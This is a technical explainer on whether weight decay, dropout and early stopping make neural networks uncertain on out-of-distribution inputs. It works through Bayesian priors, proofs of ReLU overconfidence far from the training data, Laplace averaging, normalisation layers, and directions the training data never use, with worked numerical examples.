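# Do weight decay, dropout and early stopping make neural networks uncertain far from their training data?

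## The question, the three regularisers and the meanings of "far from the data"

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures the error on a set of examples. A large network can fit those examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. Regularisers are changes to training that counter overfitting. Three of the most common are weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step; dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training; and early stopping, which ends training before the loss levels off.

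Practitioners tune these three regularisers for accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data (in-distribution inputs). Networks in use also receive inputs from other sources, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and often make wrong predictions on them with high confidence. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, names this overconfidence as the most prominent failure on such data. An ignorance prior, which is a starting belief that favours no answer, would guard against it by keeping the prediction flat wherever no data bear on it. The question is whether weight decay, dropout and early stopping supply such a prior as a by-product.

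The case for a yes is easiest to make for weight decay. Suppose that, before seeing any data, one believes that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule the probability of the weights w given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given w, times this prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p(w | data) = −log p(data | w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + constant

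Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term on the right is the usual training loss and the second is a penalty on the squared weights, so minimising the penalised loss finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Statisticians call the result the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and textbooks such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) present weight decay in these terms. A network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) motivates weight decay similarly, saying that the function that is zero everywhere is in some sense the simplest and that the distance of the weights from zero measures how complex a function is.

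This argument has a gap, because a prior on weights is not a prior on predictions. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, illustrate this with a regression model that has two parameters, each with a zero-centred Gaussian prior. The model adds two bell-shaped bumps whose heights are the exponentials of the parameters. Since exp(0) = 1, setting both parameters to zero gives two bumps of height 1 rather than a flat line. They also point out that one can rewrite any model so that any chosen setting of its parameters becomes the most probable one.

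In a deep network the weights of successive layers multiply one another, so a Gaussian prior on the weights gives the units in deeper layers a prior with heavier tails. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves that the prior on the units of layer ℓ is "sub-Weibull" with tail index ℓ/2. The probability of a value beyond x falls off like exp(−x²) in the first layer, exp(−x) in the second and exp(−√x) in the fourth. Large values deep in the network are therefore much more probable under the prior than large weights are.

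The centre of a prior also differs from a typical draw from it. All-zero weights are the most probable setting, but with a million weights of variance one, the squared length of a random draw is about a million, and hardly any draw lies near zero. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues drew weights for a 20-layer image classifier from a Gaussian of variance one and ran each untrained network on real photographs. Any one network gave high probability to the same few classes whatever the photograph. Only the average over 100 networks came close to equal probabilities for all ten classes. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) disputes how much this matters. It attributes the effect to a badly chosen variance, finds fairly even class probabilities for a good range of other variances,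 and adds that data would quickly override such a bias. Wenzel and colleagues had tried a prior scaled to the size of each layer and got similar results. Whoever is right about the scale, ordinary training produces a single network, and its class probabilities need not be even just because the average over many networks is.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds that no theory shows the Gaussian to be the better prior, and that it became the default because it is mathematically convenient. Training can also encourage flat predictions away from the data directly. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, keep the weight penalty and add a second penalty that pulls the network's outputs towards zero at a chosen set of extra inputs. On a toy problem with two interleaved crescents of points, they report better-calibrated uncertainty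 away from the crescents than with the weight penalty alone. The example is only two-dimensional, but it illustrates what weight decay lacks, which is a term that depends on inputs outside the training set.

### How each regulariser changes training

Write w for the weights, g for the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, η for the learning rate (the step size) and λ for the strength of weight decay. One step of plain gradient descent with weight decay is

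w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

With η = 0.01 and λ = 3, each step multiplies the weights by 0.97 before applying the update from the data. Zhang and colleagues use these values in a demonstration with 200 input variables and only 20 training examples. Half the sum of squared weights ended at about 0.0014, compared with 0.0096 without decay. Decay raised the training error and lowered the error on held-out data. For plain gradient descent, this rule is the same as adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, but for other optimisers the two can differ. In the Gaussian interpretation, λ equals 1/(nσ²) when the loss is an average over n examples, so a fixed prior has less influence as n grows. In practice, people choose λ by trying several values on held-out data, so it hardly expresses a prior belief.

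Many implementations don't apply weight decay to the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums, so a network whose weights have all shrunk to zero still produces an output determined by its last layer's biases. At its usual strengths, weight decay is too weak to stop a large network from fitting its training set perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues note, so its benefit may come from favouring one perfect fit over another.

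Dropout with probability p replaces the value h of each unit, at every training step, by

h′ = 0 with probability p, and h′ = h/(1 − p) otherwise

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average at h. With p = 0.5, each unit is either set to zero or doubled, with equal probability. Randomly dropping units keeps later layers from relying too heavily on any one of them. Users normally switch dropout off for prediction. In test-time dropout, also called Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through many random masks, average the outputs, and treat disagreement among the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. A result about training with dropout may not hold for predicting with dropout, or vice versa.

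Early stopping limits the number of training updates without changing the update rule. Usually, the programmer measures the loss on a validation set (held-out examples from the same source) after each pass through the training data, and stops training once that loss has failed to improve by some small amount for a set number of passes. Zhang and colleagues report that early stopping matters most when some labels are wrong or inherently variable, because networks tend to fit the clean examples first and the mislabelled ones later. Its link to ignorance is looser than that of weight decay. Weights that have had less time to move stay nearer their random starting values, and whether those values give flat predictions depends on how the programmer drew them. The decision to stop also depends only on in-distribution data.

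### What a network's "uncertainty" can mean

A classifier computes one score per class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits o₁, o₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's confidence is the largest probability, here 0.67. Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, depends on the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when one class has probability one, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all the probabilities are equal. In this example it is 0.83, out of a possible 1.10.

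A flat softmax output can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a blurred photograph may fit "cat" and "dog" equally well however many photographs the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would remove it. This is the kind that should grow on OOD inputs. A single softmax output does not separate the two. Bayesian methods try to separate them by comparing the predictions of many plausible weight settings, which MAP training cannot do because it keeps only one.

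A classifier is uncertain, in the simplest sense, when it gives every class the same probability. This happens when its logits are equal, so a ten-class network whose logits are all zero gives each class a probability of 0.1. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so in this case it pulls the network towards uncertainty, as long as the biases shrink too.

If the biases are free, a network with zero weights instead outputs its best constant prediction, the single output that minimises the training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier under the usual loss, this is the class frequencies of the training set. Trained networks often move towards this output on shifted inputs. If the classes are equally common, the prediction is uniform, just as it is with zero biases. But if nine tenths of the training images show cats, the best constant prediction is "cat" with confidence 0.9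 and an entropy of 0.33, less than half of the two-class maximum of 0.69. That may be reasonable for another image from the same source, but it is a confident mistake on an X-ray.

In regression, where the output is a quantity and not a class, "uncertain" means a wide predicted spread, and an output of zero doesn't indicate uncertainty. Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019) observe in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* that standard regression networks output only a mean. If a network predicts house prices in dollars, an output of zero means that the house is worth $0. If the analyst first subtracted the average price, as is common, zero means that the house is worth the average price, which is more reasonable but just as definite. Shrinking such a network's output towards zero therefore changes its prediction without making it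 more uncertain.

Some regression networks do have a second output, for the variance. Scalia and colleagues describe the standard way to train them, with a loss that averages the following over the examples:

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

In this formula, y is the true value, and μ and σ² are the network's predicted mean and variance for that input. A large σ² reduces the penalty for an error, and the logarithm stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The network therefore learns to output a variance that reflects how noisy the data are around the training inputs, which is aleatoric uncertainty. This variance cannot measure uncertainty about the weights. Many networks output log σ², in which case an output of zero means a variance of one rather than a lack of knowledge.

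For regression, a Gaussian prior on weights does imply a spread of predictions, but the spread is across different networks. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) draws many sets of weights from zero-centred Gaussians and plots the resulting functions. They scatter around zero, more widely when the prior variance is larger. Training with weight decay produces only one function, so the spread is lost.

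### Three ways for an input to be far from the data

The simplest way to leave the training data is to take a familiar input and multiply all its numbers by 10, then by 1,000. For a house, the larger factor gives a thousand times the floor area and a thousand times the rooms. The scaled input lies in the same direction from the origin as the original, but much further out, and common networks still make predictions for it with high confidence.

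An input can also differ from the training data along an unused direction, one in which every training input has the value zero. In collections of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image, so the training images provide no information about how a network should respond to a bright corner. Such an input need not be large or distant from the data, because even a faintly lit corner is new. A network's features, the values that its inner layers compute from the input, can also have unused directions.

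Most experiments use neither of these and instead test the network on a benchmark OOD set, a second collection of real data whose classes do not overlap with the first. Researchers often train a classifier on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then show it photographs of house numbers. None of the ten classes is correct for a house number, so the network should be uncertain. Yet the pixel values cover the same range, and house numbers have edges, corners and patches of colour much like those on a lorry. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the 50,000 training photographs almost certainly vary at least slightly in every direction of that space. House numbers are unfamiliar to a person because they mean something different from animals and vehicles, but whether they are far from the training data for the network depends on the features it has learned.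 Theorems about scaled-up inputs or unused directions therefore do not establish how a network will behave on a benchmark, and benchmark results do not test them.

### Lower confidence everywhere, or only where it is due

Two measurements recur in these experiments. Mean confidence is the largest class probability, averaged over a set of inputs. For ten classes it can range from 0.1 to 1, and an ignorance prior would produce a low value on an OOD set. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score, such as low confidence, separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. It is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as less familiar than a random in-distribution input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

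The two can come apart completely. In a two-class model the confidence depends only on the gap d between the logits and equals 1/(1 + exp(−|d|)). Take a familiar input with a gap of 4 and an unfamiliar one with a gap of 2, and halve every logit of the model:

| | Confidence before | Confidence after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input (gap 4) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar input (gap 2) | 0.88 | 0.73 |

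Halving the gaps has lowered confidence on the unfamiliar input by 15 points, but it keeps all inputs in the same order. The AUROC is therefore unchanged, and the model is no better at telling the two kinds of input apart. It is also now as unsure of the familiar input as it used to be of the unfamiliar one.

Weight decay could easily have this effect. In a three-layer network without biases, built from the common ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, shrinking every weight by a fifth multiplies the logits by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half, on every input. Real weight decay does not shrink all weights in proportion, because fitting the training data counteracts the decay more for some weights than for others. Any selective effect must come from these differences.

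With three or more classes, halving the logits can change how some inputs rank by confidence. If one input's top logit leads both rivals by 2 and another's leads them by 1.2 and 10, their confidences are 0.79 and 0.77 before halving, and 0.58 and 0.64 after. A small change in AUROC may therefore be due only to rescaling.

AUROC alone would mislead in the opposite direction. A classifier with confidence 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.97 on every unfamiliar one has a perfect AUROC of 1, although its predictions on unfamiliar inputs are far from flat. An ignorance prior must produce both low mean confidence on OOD inputs and a high AUROC against in-distribution ones.

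## Proofs about inputs scaled up without limit

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t moves it away from the training data in the way that is easiest to analyse exactly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018) prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction as t grows, whereas an ignorance prior would flatten the class probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on how the weights were trained, so it also covers networks trained with weight decay, dropout or early stopping.

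### Why confidence tends to 1

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its value on unchanged, or off, giving zero. Fix, for the moment, which units are on and which are off. Each layer is then an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, and a chain of affine maps is again affine. For every input that produces this on/off pattern, the logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

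where V is a matrix with one row per class and a contains one constant per class. Another pattern gives another V and another a. Since N hidden units allow at most 2ᴺ patterns, the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own affine formula. Flat boundaries separate the regions, and each region is convex: a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. Convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU units and average or max pooling all preserve this structure.

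Now follow the ray of points tx outwards from the origin. Once the ray has left a region it cannot come back, because the segment between the two visits would have to lie inside the region. As there are finitely many regions, the ray changes region only finitely often, and beyond some value of t it stays in one of them for good. A single V and a apply from there on. If vₖ is the row of V for class k, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

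t (vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The constants stay the same while the first term grows in proportion to t. Let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ·x. Its lead over every other class grows without limit, and therefore

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gapₖⱼ)) → 1, where the sum runs over the other classes

Confidence need not rise steadily to 1 as t grows. Suppose the three logits in the final region are 2t, 1.5t + 3 and −t + 1. At t = 1, the second class leads with a confidence of 0.91. At t = 6, the first two classes tie at 0.5, but by t = 20 the first class has a confidence of 0.999. An experimenter who stopped at t = 6 would wrongly conclude that the network becomes uncertain far from its training data.

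The theorem's only condition is that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Identical rows would keep the gap between two classes' scores constant, and if those classes had the highest scores, the confidence would stay below 1. Distinct rows can still tie for particular inputs, possibly including one that lies wholly in an unused direction, so the result holds for "almost" every x. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the output is constant anyway, and a violation would affect only the inputs in that region. A violation can occur, for instance, where every unit of some layer is off, because V is then zero. A regulariser that acted as an ignorance prior would have to produce identical rows in every region that extends to infinity, and they say that how training could enforce this is completely open.

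### What regularisation changes

The effect already appears in a classifier with one input x, one weight w and no bias. It gives class A the probability σ(wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the softmax for two classes. Train it on two examples, x = +1 from class A and x = −1 from class B. Each has the loss log(1 + exp(−w)), so with a penalty of strength λ training minimises

log(1 + exp(−w)) + (λ/2)w²

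Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as w grows and training never settles. With it, the minimum lies where λw = 1/(1 + exp(w)). For λ = 0.1 the solution is a weight of about 1.63. The classifier then has a confidence of 0.84 on its two training points and of more than 0.999 at x = 5, where it has seen nothing. Other penalties give the following results:

| Penalty λ | Weight | Confidence at x = 1 | Confidence at x = 5 | Distance at which confidence reaches 0.999 |
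|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 | above 0.999 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | above 0.999 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 142 |

No finite penalty brings this weight to zero. At w = 0 the penalty has zero slope and the training loss has a slope of −1/2, so the minimum is always at a positive weight. Stronger decay therefore means that inputs must be larger before the classifier becomes highly confident, but it still becomes so eventually. This can help if inputs never get very large. However, the logit is proportional to x, so under every penalty the classifier is more confident at 5 than at 1. A penalty that makes its prediction nearly uniform at 5 therefore makes its predictions on the training points even closer to uniform.

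Early stopping works the same way. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and the confidence reaches 0.999 at a distance of 138. If the random starting weight is negative, stopping too soon leaves it negative, and the classifier becomes certain of the wrong class at large distances. With λ = 0.1, adding dropout to the input with p = 0.5 lowers the best weight from 1.63 to 1.06, which increases the distance at which confidence reaches 0.999 from 4.2 to 6.5. Each regulariser changes how steeply the logit rises, but the confidence still approaches 1.

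There is an exception for networks with more than one layer. If w is replaced by a product of two weights, w₂w₁, with the same penalty on both, the loss improves only when both weights move away from zero together. For λ of 0.5 or more, the penalized loss is lowest when both weights are zero. The classifier then outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it is the constant network that the theorem's condition excludes. For any λ below 0.5, the product of the weights is log((1 − λ)/λ), which is positive, and the confidence again tends to 1. Weight decay can therefore make the network uncertain far from the training data, but in this example only by making it equally uncertain on the training data.

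Adjusting the outputs after training fails for the same reason. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits, and therefore their slopes, by a constant. Hein and colleagues note that temperature scaling cannot detect these inputs.

### Units that respond only near the data

Some networks do become uncertain far away. In a radial basis function (RBF) network each unit stores one training point and responds only to inputs near it, so that the logit of class k is

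fₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here xₗ is a stored point, cₖₗ is a trained coefficient and γ determines how quickly the response fades. Far from all stored points every term vanishes, all the logits approach zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues also work out how far is far enough. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

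r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest summed difference between the coefficients of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.6. A weight decay that halved all the coefficients would bring it down to about 2.5. The flat prediction comes from the shape of the units, and regularisation does little more than shift the border slightly. The two kinds of network show that training on the same data with the same loss can lead to opposite predictions far away.

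### Straight lines in regression

A ReLU network that predicts a quantity is also affine in its outermost regions, so its prediction continues along a straight line there, but this doesn't establish how soon the line begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove how quickly the predictions of two-layer networks approach a line. They assume an infinitely wide network trained on the squared error by plain gradient descent with tiny steps, a setting known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction comes within ε of a constant at a distance of order 1/ε. In their experiments, the straight line began almost immediately outside the training range. Lines fitted to the trained networks' predictions there always explained more than 99% of the variation (an R² above 0.99). Linear behaviour appeared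 across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

Xu and colleagues also prove that straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true relation is a straight line and the training data cover all directions. In their tests, it failed for quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. Whether or not the extrapolation is correct, the prediction doesn't indicate uncertainty. A network that predicts house prices from floor area will keep adding the same amount per square metre, even for a house the size of a city. It doesn't return to the average price, and its single output cannot show a wider range of likely prices. Adding a second output for the logarithm of the variance doesn't solve this. That output also ends as a straight line, so the predicted variance grows or shrinks exponentially with distance, depending on the slope in the last region. If the slope is negative, the predicted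 uncertainty falls as inputs get further from the training data.

In the preprint *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with other activation functions on y = x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, the outputs of networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in current language models, also followed straight lines. At x = 200, one returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. The outputs of 14 of the 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides. In the other network, all the input weights had the same sign, and the output returned to a constant on one side. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target at the edge of the training range is 9. Bounded units keep predictions from growing without limit, but the level at which the output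 settles depends on which units remain active.

### Averaging over many weight settings

The proofs so far concern single networks, whereas Bayesian methods average the predictions of many. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse this averaging for classification with two classes. They place a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained network. One way to choose its width is the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the penalised loss at the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply.

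At each input the logit now has a mean m and a variance v. To a good approximation the averaged probability is

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Both the mean and the standard deviation √v eventually grow in proportion to the distance t. The 1 under the root becomes negligible and t cancels, so the averaged confidence tends to a constant that depends only on the ratio of mean to standard deviation.

The same result follows without the formula. Far away, almost every sampled network gives one of the two classes a probability near 1. The averaged probability of a class is then the share of sampled networks that assign the input to it, which for a Gaussian logit is the probability that the logit is positive. That share is 0.84 if the mean equals the standard deviation (the approximate formula gives 0.83), 0.98 if the mean is twice the standard deviation, and 0.69 if it is half. The average stays below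 1 because some networks assign the input to the other class. It would reach 0.5 only if the mean were negligible compared with the standard deviation. Scaling the input doesn't make it negligible, because both are multiplied by the same factor.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is enough to keep this limit below 1. The limit is at most σ(‖μ‖ / (s√(π/8))), where μ is the mean of those weights and s² is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. When s is small, this bound is too close to 1 to be useful in practice. For example, if s is a tenth of ‖μ‖, the bound is 0.9999999.

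Weight decay has two conflicting effects on this limit. Stronger decay corresponds to a smaller prior variance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that if the trained network's weights stay fixed, a smaller prior variance raises the averaged confidence. The networks being averaged differ less, and at zero variance the averaged confidence equals that of the single network. But retraining with stronger decay also shrinks the weights and therefore the mean logit, which lowers confidence.

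The one-weight classifier shows both effects. With two examples, λ = 0.1 corresponds to a prior variance of 5, and the Laplace approximation gives the weight of 1.63 a standard deviation of 1.45. The averaged confidence is about 0.77 on the training points and approaches 0.87 far away. Reducing the prior variance to 0.5 without retraining raises this limit to 0.99. Retraining with the matching penalty, λ = 1, lowers the limit to 0.74, but also lowers the confidence on the training points to 0.59. In all three cases, the averaged confidence is higher far away than on the training points.

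Kristiadi and colleagues trained image classifiers on four two-class tasks, then showed them random noise with every pixel multiplied by 100. The single networks had mean confidences between 0.99 and 1.00 on the noise. Averaging over the last layer reduced this to between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is the minimum for two classes. It also reduced confidence on ordinary test images, from between 0.95 and 1.00 to between 0.67 and 0.81. Even so, the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates test images from noise, rose from values at or below chance to between 0.94 and 1.00. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the result was 0.17 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but 0.999 for one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. These figures partly reflect tuning, because the experimenters chose the prior variance to make the network confident on validation images and uncertain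 on uniform noise.

Scaling every number in an input is an artificial kind of shift. In a hospital, for example, one measurement might drift while the others stay normal. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) let one feature grow and hold the rest fixed. If V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, the class probabilities converge to fixed values. So do the average probabilities of an ensemble and several measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the disagreement between networks. Test-time dropout also averages ReLU networks, one per mask, and its uncertainty levels off at a value that depends on its own ratio of mean to spread. The limiting uncertainty may be high or low, but it stops changing with distance, and Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such measures cannot reliably identify OOD inputs.

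### Adding the missing uncertainty

Averaged predictions become flat only if the standard deviation of the logit grows faster than its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, a follow-up paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), traces the problem to the finite number of ReLU units, which makes the variance grow like t². The standard deviation then grows like t, as the mean does. The paper adds a random function built from infinitely many ReLU units whose kinks lie at ever greater distances. More of these units become active as the input moves outwards, and the variance grows like t³. The ratio of mean to standard deviation then falls like 1/√t. If that ratio is 1 at t = 1, it is 0.1 at t = 100, where the averaged confidence in the two-class case is 0.54.

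With this addition, and under the same kind of approximation as before, the confidence provably tends to 1/K for any number of classes K. The added function has a mean of zero and almost no variance near the data, so adding it to a trained network leaves the average logits unchanged. Tests on scaled-up images agreed with the proof. Without the addition, the Bayesian networks did not reach uniform predictions on any of the four datasets, and they were furthest from uniform on MNIST.

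A single network can also avoid false certainty if it has somewhere else to put its probability. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features in the last hidden layer. The extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with weights that must be positive:

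z_extra = Σᵢ uᵢ gᵢ(x)² + b, with every uᵢ > 0

As the features gᵢ grow, their squares grow faster. For example, with a single feature g, an ordinary logit of 2g and an extra logit of 0.01g², the ordinary logit is larger until g = 200, and the extra logit is larger after that. For ReLU networks whose regions satisfy a condition like the one on identical rows, Rashid and colleagues prove that almost every input ends up in the extra class when scaled up far enough.

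They trained the extra class on a separate collection of OOD images, so that it also responds to unfamiliar inputs that are not especially large. Training on OOD images alone does not guarantee low confidence as inputs are scaled up without limit. In a two-dimensional demonstration, they also trained a network by Outlier Exposure, which rewards flat predictions on a set of OOD examples. The network's confidence fell just outside the training data but rose again further out.

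Both remedies add to the model a term that grows faster than the ordinary logits, whereas weight decay, dropout and early stopping do not.

### Normalisation layers

The argument about rays fails if the network discards the size of its input. Layer normalisation roughly does this by subtracting the layer's average from each unit's value and dividing by the layer's standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 1,000 leaves the result unchanged. Everything computed from the normalised values stays bounded, and Rashid and colleagues point out that such a network cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence. Batch normalisation does not impose this bound, because it rescales each unit using averages over training examples, and an OOD input can lie arbitrarily far from those.

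Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*) study regression with infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent. They prove that the prediction, averaged over random starts, is bounded if the network has at least one normalisation layer, in any position. Without one, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. They also trained finite networks with two layers of 128 ReLU units on three simple curves. The networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of those with a normalisation layer soon levelled off, whatever the layer's position.

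A bounded output can still vary. Ziomek and colleagues' bound grows with the number of training examples and may be far above typical outputs. It also depends on training. They prove that, even with normalisation, no single bound covers the outputs of every weight setting that minimises the training loss.

In a classifier, a logit gap capped at 7 still allows a confidence of 0.999. Weight decay can lower this cap, though it cannot lower the limit of 1 that confidence approaches in a plain ReLU network. If the last layer directly follows a normalisation layer with d units, and we ignore the learned rescaling that usually comes with it, the normalised values form a vector of length √d. The logit gap between two classes is then at most √d times the distance between their weight vectors, so decay that pulls those vectors together lowers the cap. But the normalised vector for a familiar input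 also has length √d, so the cap on its confidence falls just as much. Any larger drop in confidence on unfamiliar inputs would have to come from the direction of the normalised vector.

### Bounded pixels, and tests on noise and foreign images

The theorem also has limited reach for images, because pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1 and a photograph therefore can't be scaled up without limit. Whether it matters for images depends on how soon the confidence rises, which Hein and colleagues measured in work published in 2019. They trained standard classifiers on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class relative CIFAR-100. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 for all these baselines because they considered it well known that weight decay alone reduces overconfidence, and they wanted a strong comparison for their own method.

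They then multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 0.999. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, so even networks trained with weight decay became highly confident without extreme scaling. The scaled images contained pixel values outside the range that image files allow, but moving those values back into range hardly helped. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 0.95.

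The same classifiers also received inputs that nobody had scaled. Some were images from other collections. Others were noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing them at random, and then blurring the result. A further test altered each noise image, by at most 0.3 per pixel, in whatever way raised the confidence most. The mean confidences were as follows:

| Trained on | Own test images | Images from other collections | Noise | Altered noise | Flat prediction |
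|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The networks were less confident on unfamiliar images and noise than on their own test images, but the CIFAR-10 network still had a mean confidence of 0.83 on noise. Confidence could separate the two kinds of input to some extent, with an AUROC for noise ranging from 0.67 for CIFAR-100 to 0.998 for MNIST. On the altered noise, the AUROC was close to zero, which means that the networks were almost always more confident on that noise than on real images. This amount of weight decay therefore left these networks' predictions far from uniform across classes, but because every baseline had the same amount, we can't tell from these figures how much higher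 the confidence would have been without it.

Hein and colleagues then trained the networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including the nearby noise they found that raised confidence most. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered mean confidence on noise to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, and on images of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. Mean confidence stayed at 0.76 on the photographs of CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images.

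## Proofs about directions the training data never used

Weight decay comes closer to an ignorance prior in unused directions, where every training input has the value zero. Scaling up a familiar input drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 1 however strong the decay, because the classifier needs a nonzero weight on that input to fit its training data. Any weight in an unused direction is left over from the random initialization and doesn't help fit the data, but training may or may not remove it.

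### An input that is always zero

Take the classifier with one training example at +1 and one at −1, and add a second input that is zero in both. The example from class A is now (1, 0) and the one from class B is (−1, 0). The gap between the two logits is

d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is zero for both examples and plain gradient descent never changes w₂. Weight decay multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηλ at every step, so after t steps

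w₂(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ w₂(0)

Suppose that w₂ starts at 0.8, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the decay λ is 0.0005. Each step then multiplies w₂ by 0.99995. At the point (0, 5), which lies wholly in the unused direction, the confidence changes as follows:

| Steps | Weight w₂ | Confidence at (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
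| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.51 |

Meanwhile w₁ settles at about 5.83, so after 100,000 steps the classifier has a confidence of 0.997 on the two training examples but is almost undecided at (0, 5). Shrinking all the logits in proportion could not produce this difference. For inputs like (0, 5), weight decay has the same effect as an ignorance prior.

But it does so slowly. With these settings, w₂ takes about 14,000 steps to halve. The speed depends on the product ηλ, so shrinkage slows whenever a schedule lowers the learning rate.

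How w₂ decays also depends on the optimiser. AdamW, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, adjusts the step size for each weight separately but applies the decay directly to the weights. *Subspace Networks* (2025) argues that weight components outside the main gradient directions decay exponentially under AdamW, as w₂ does here. The older Adam, with a squared penalty added to the loss, divides each gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. The only gradient for w₂ comes from the penalty and equals λw₂, so the division cancels λ. At first, w₂ then moves towards zero by about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.8 almost vanishes within a few thousand steps, even if λ is very small.

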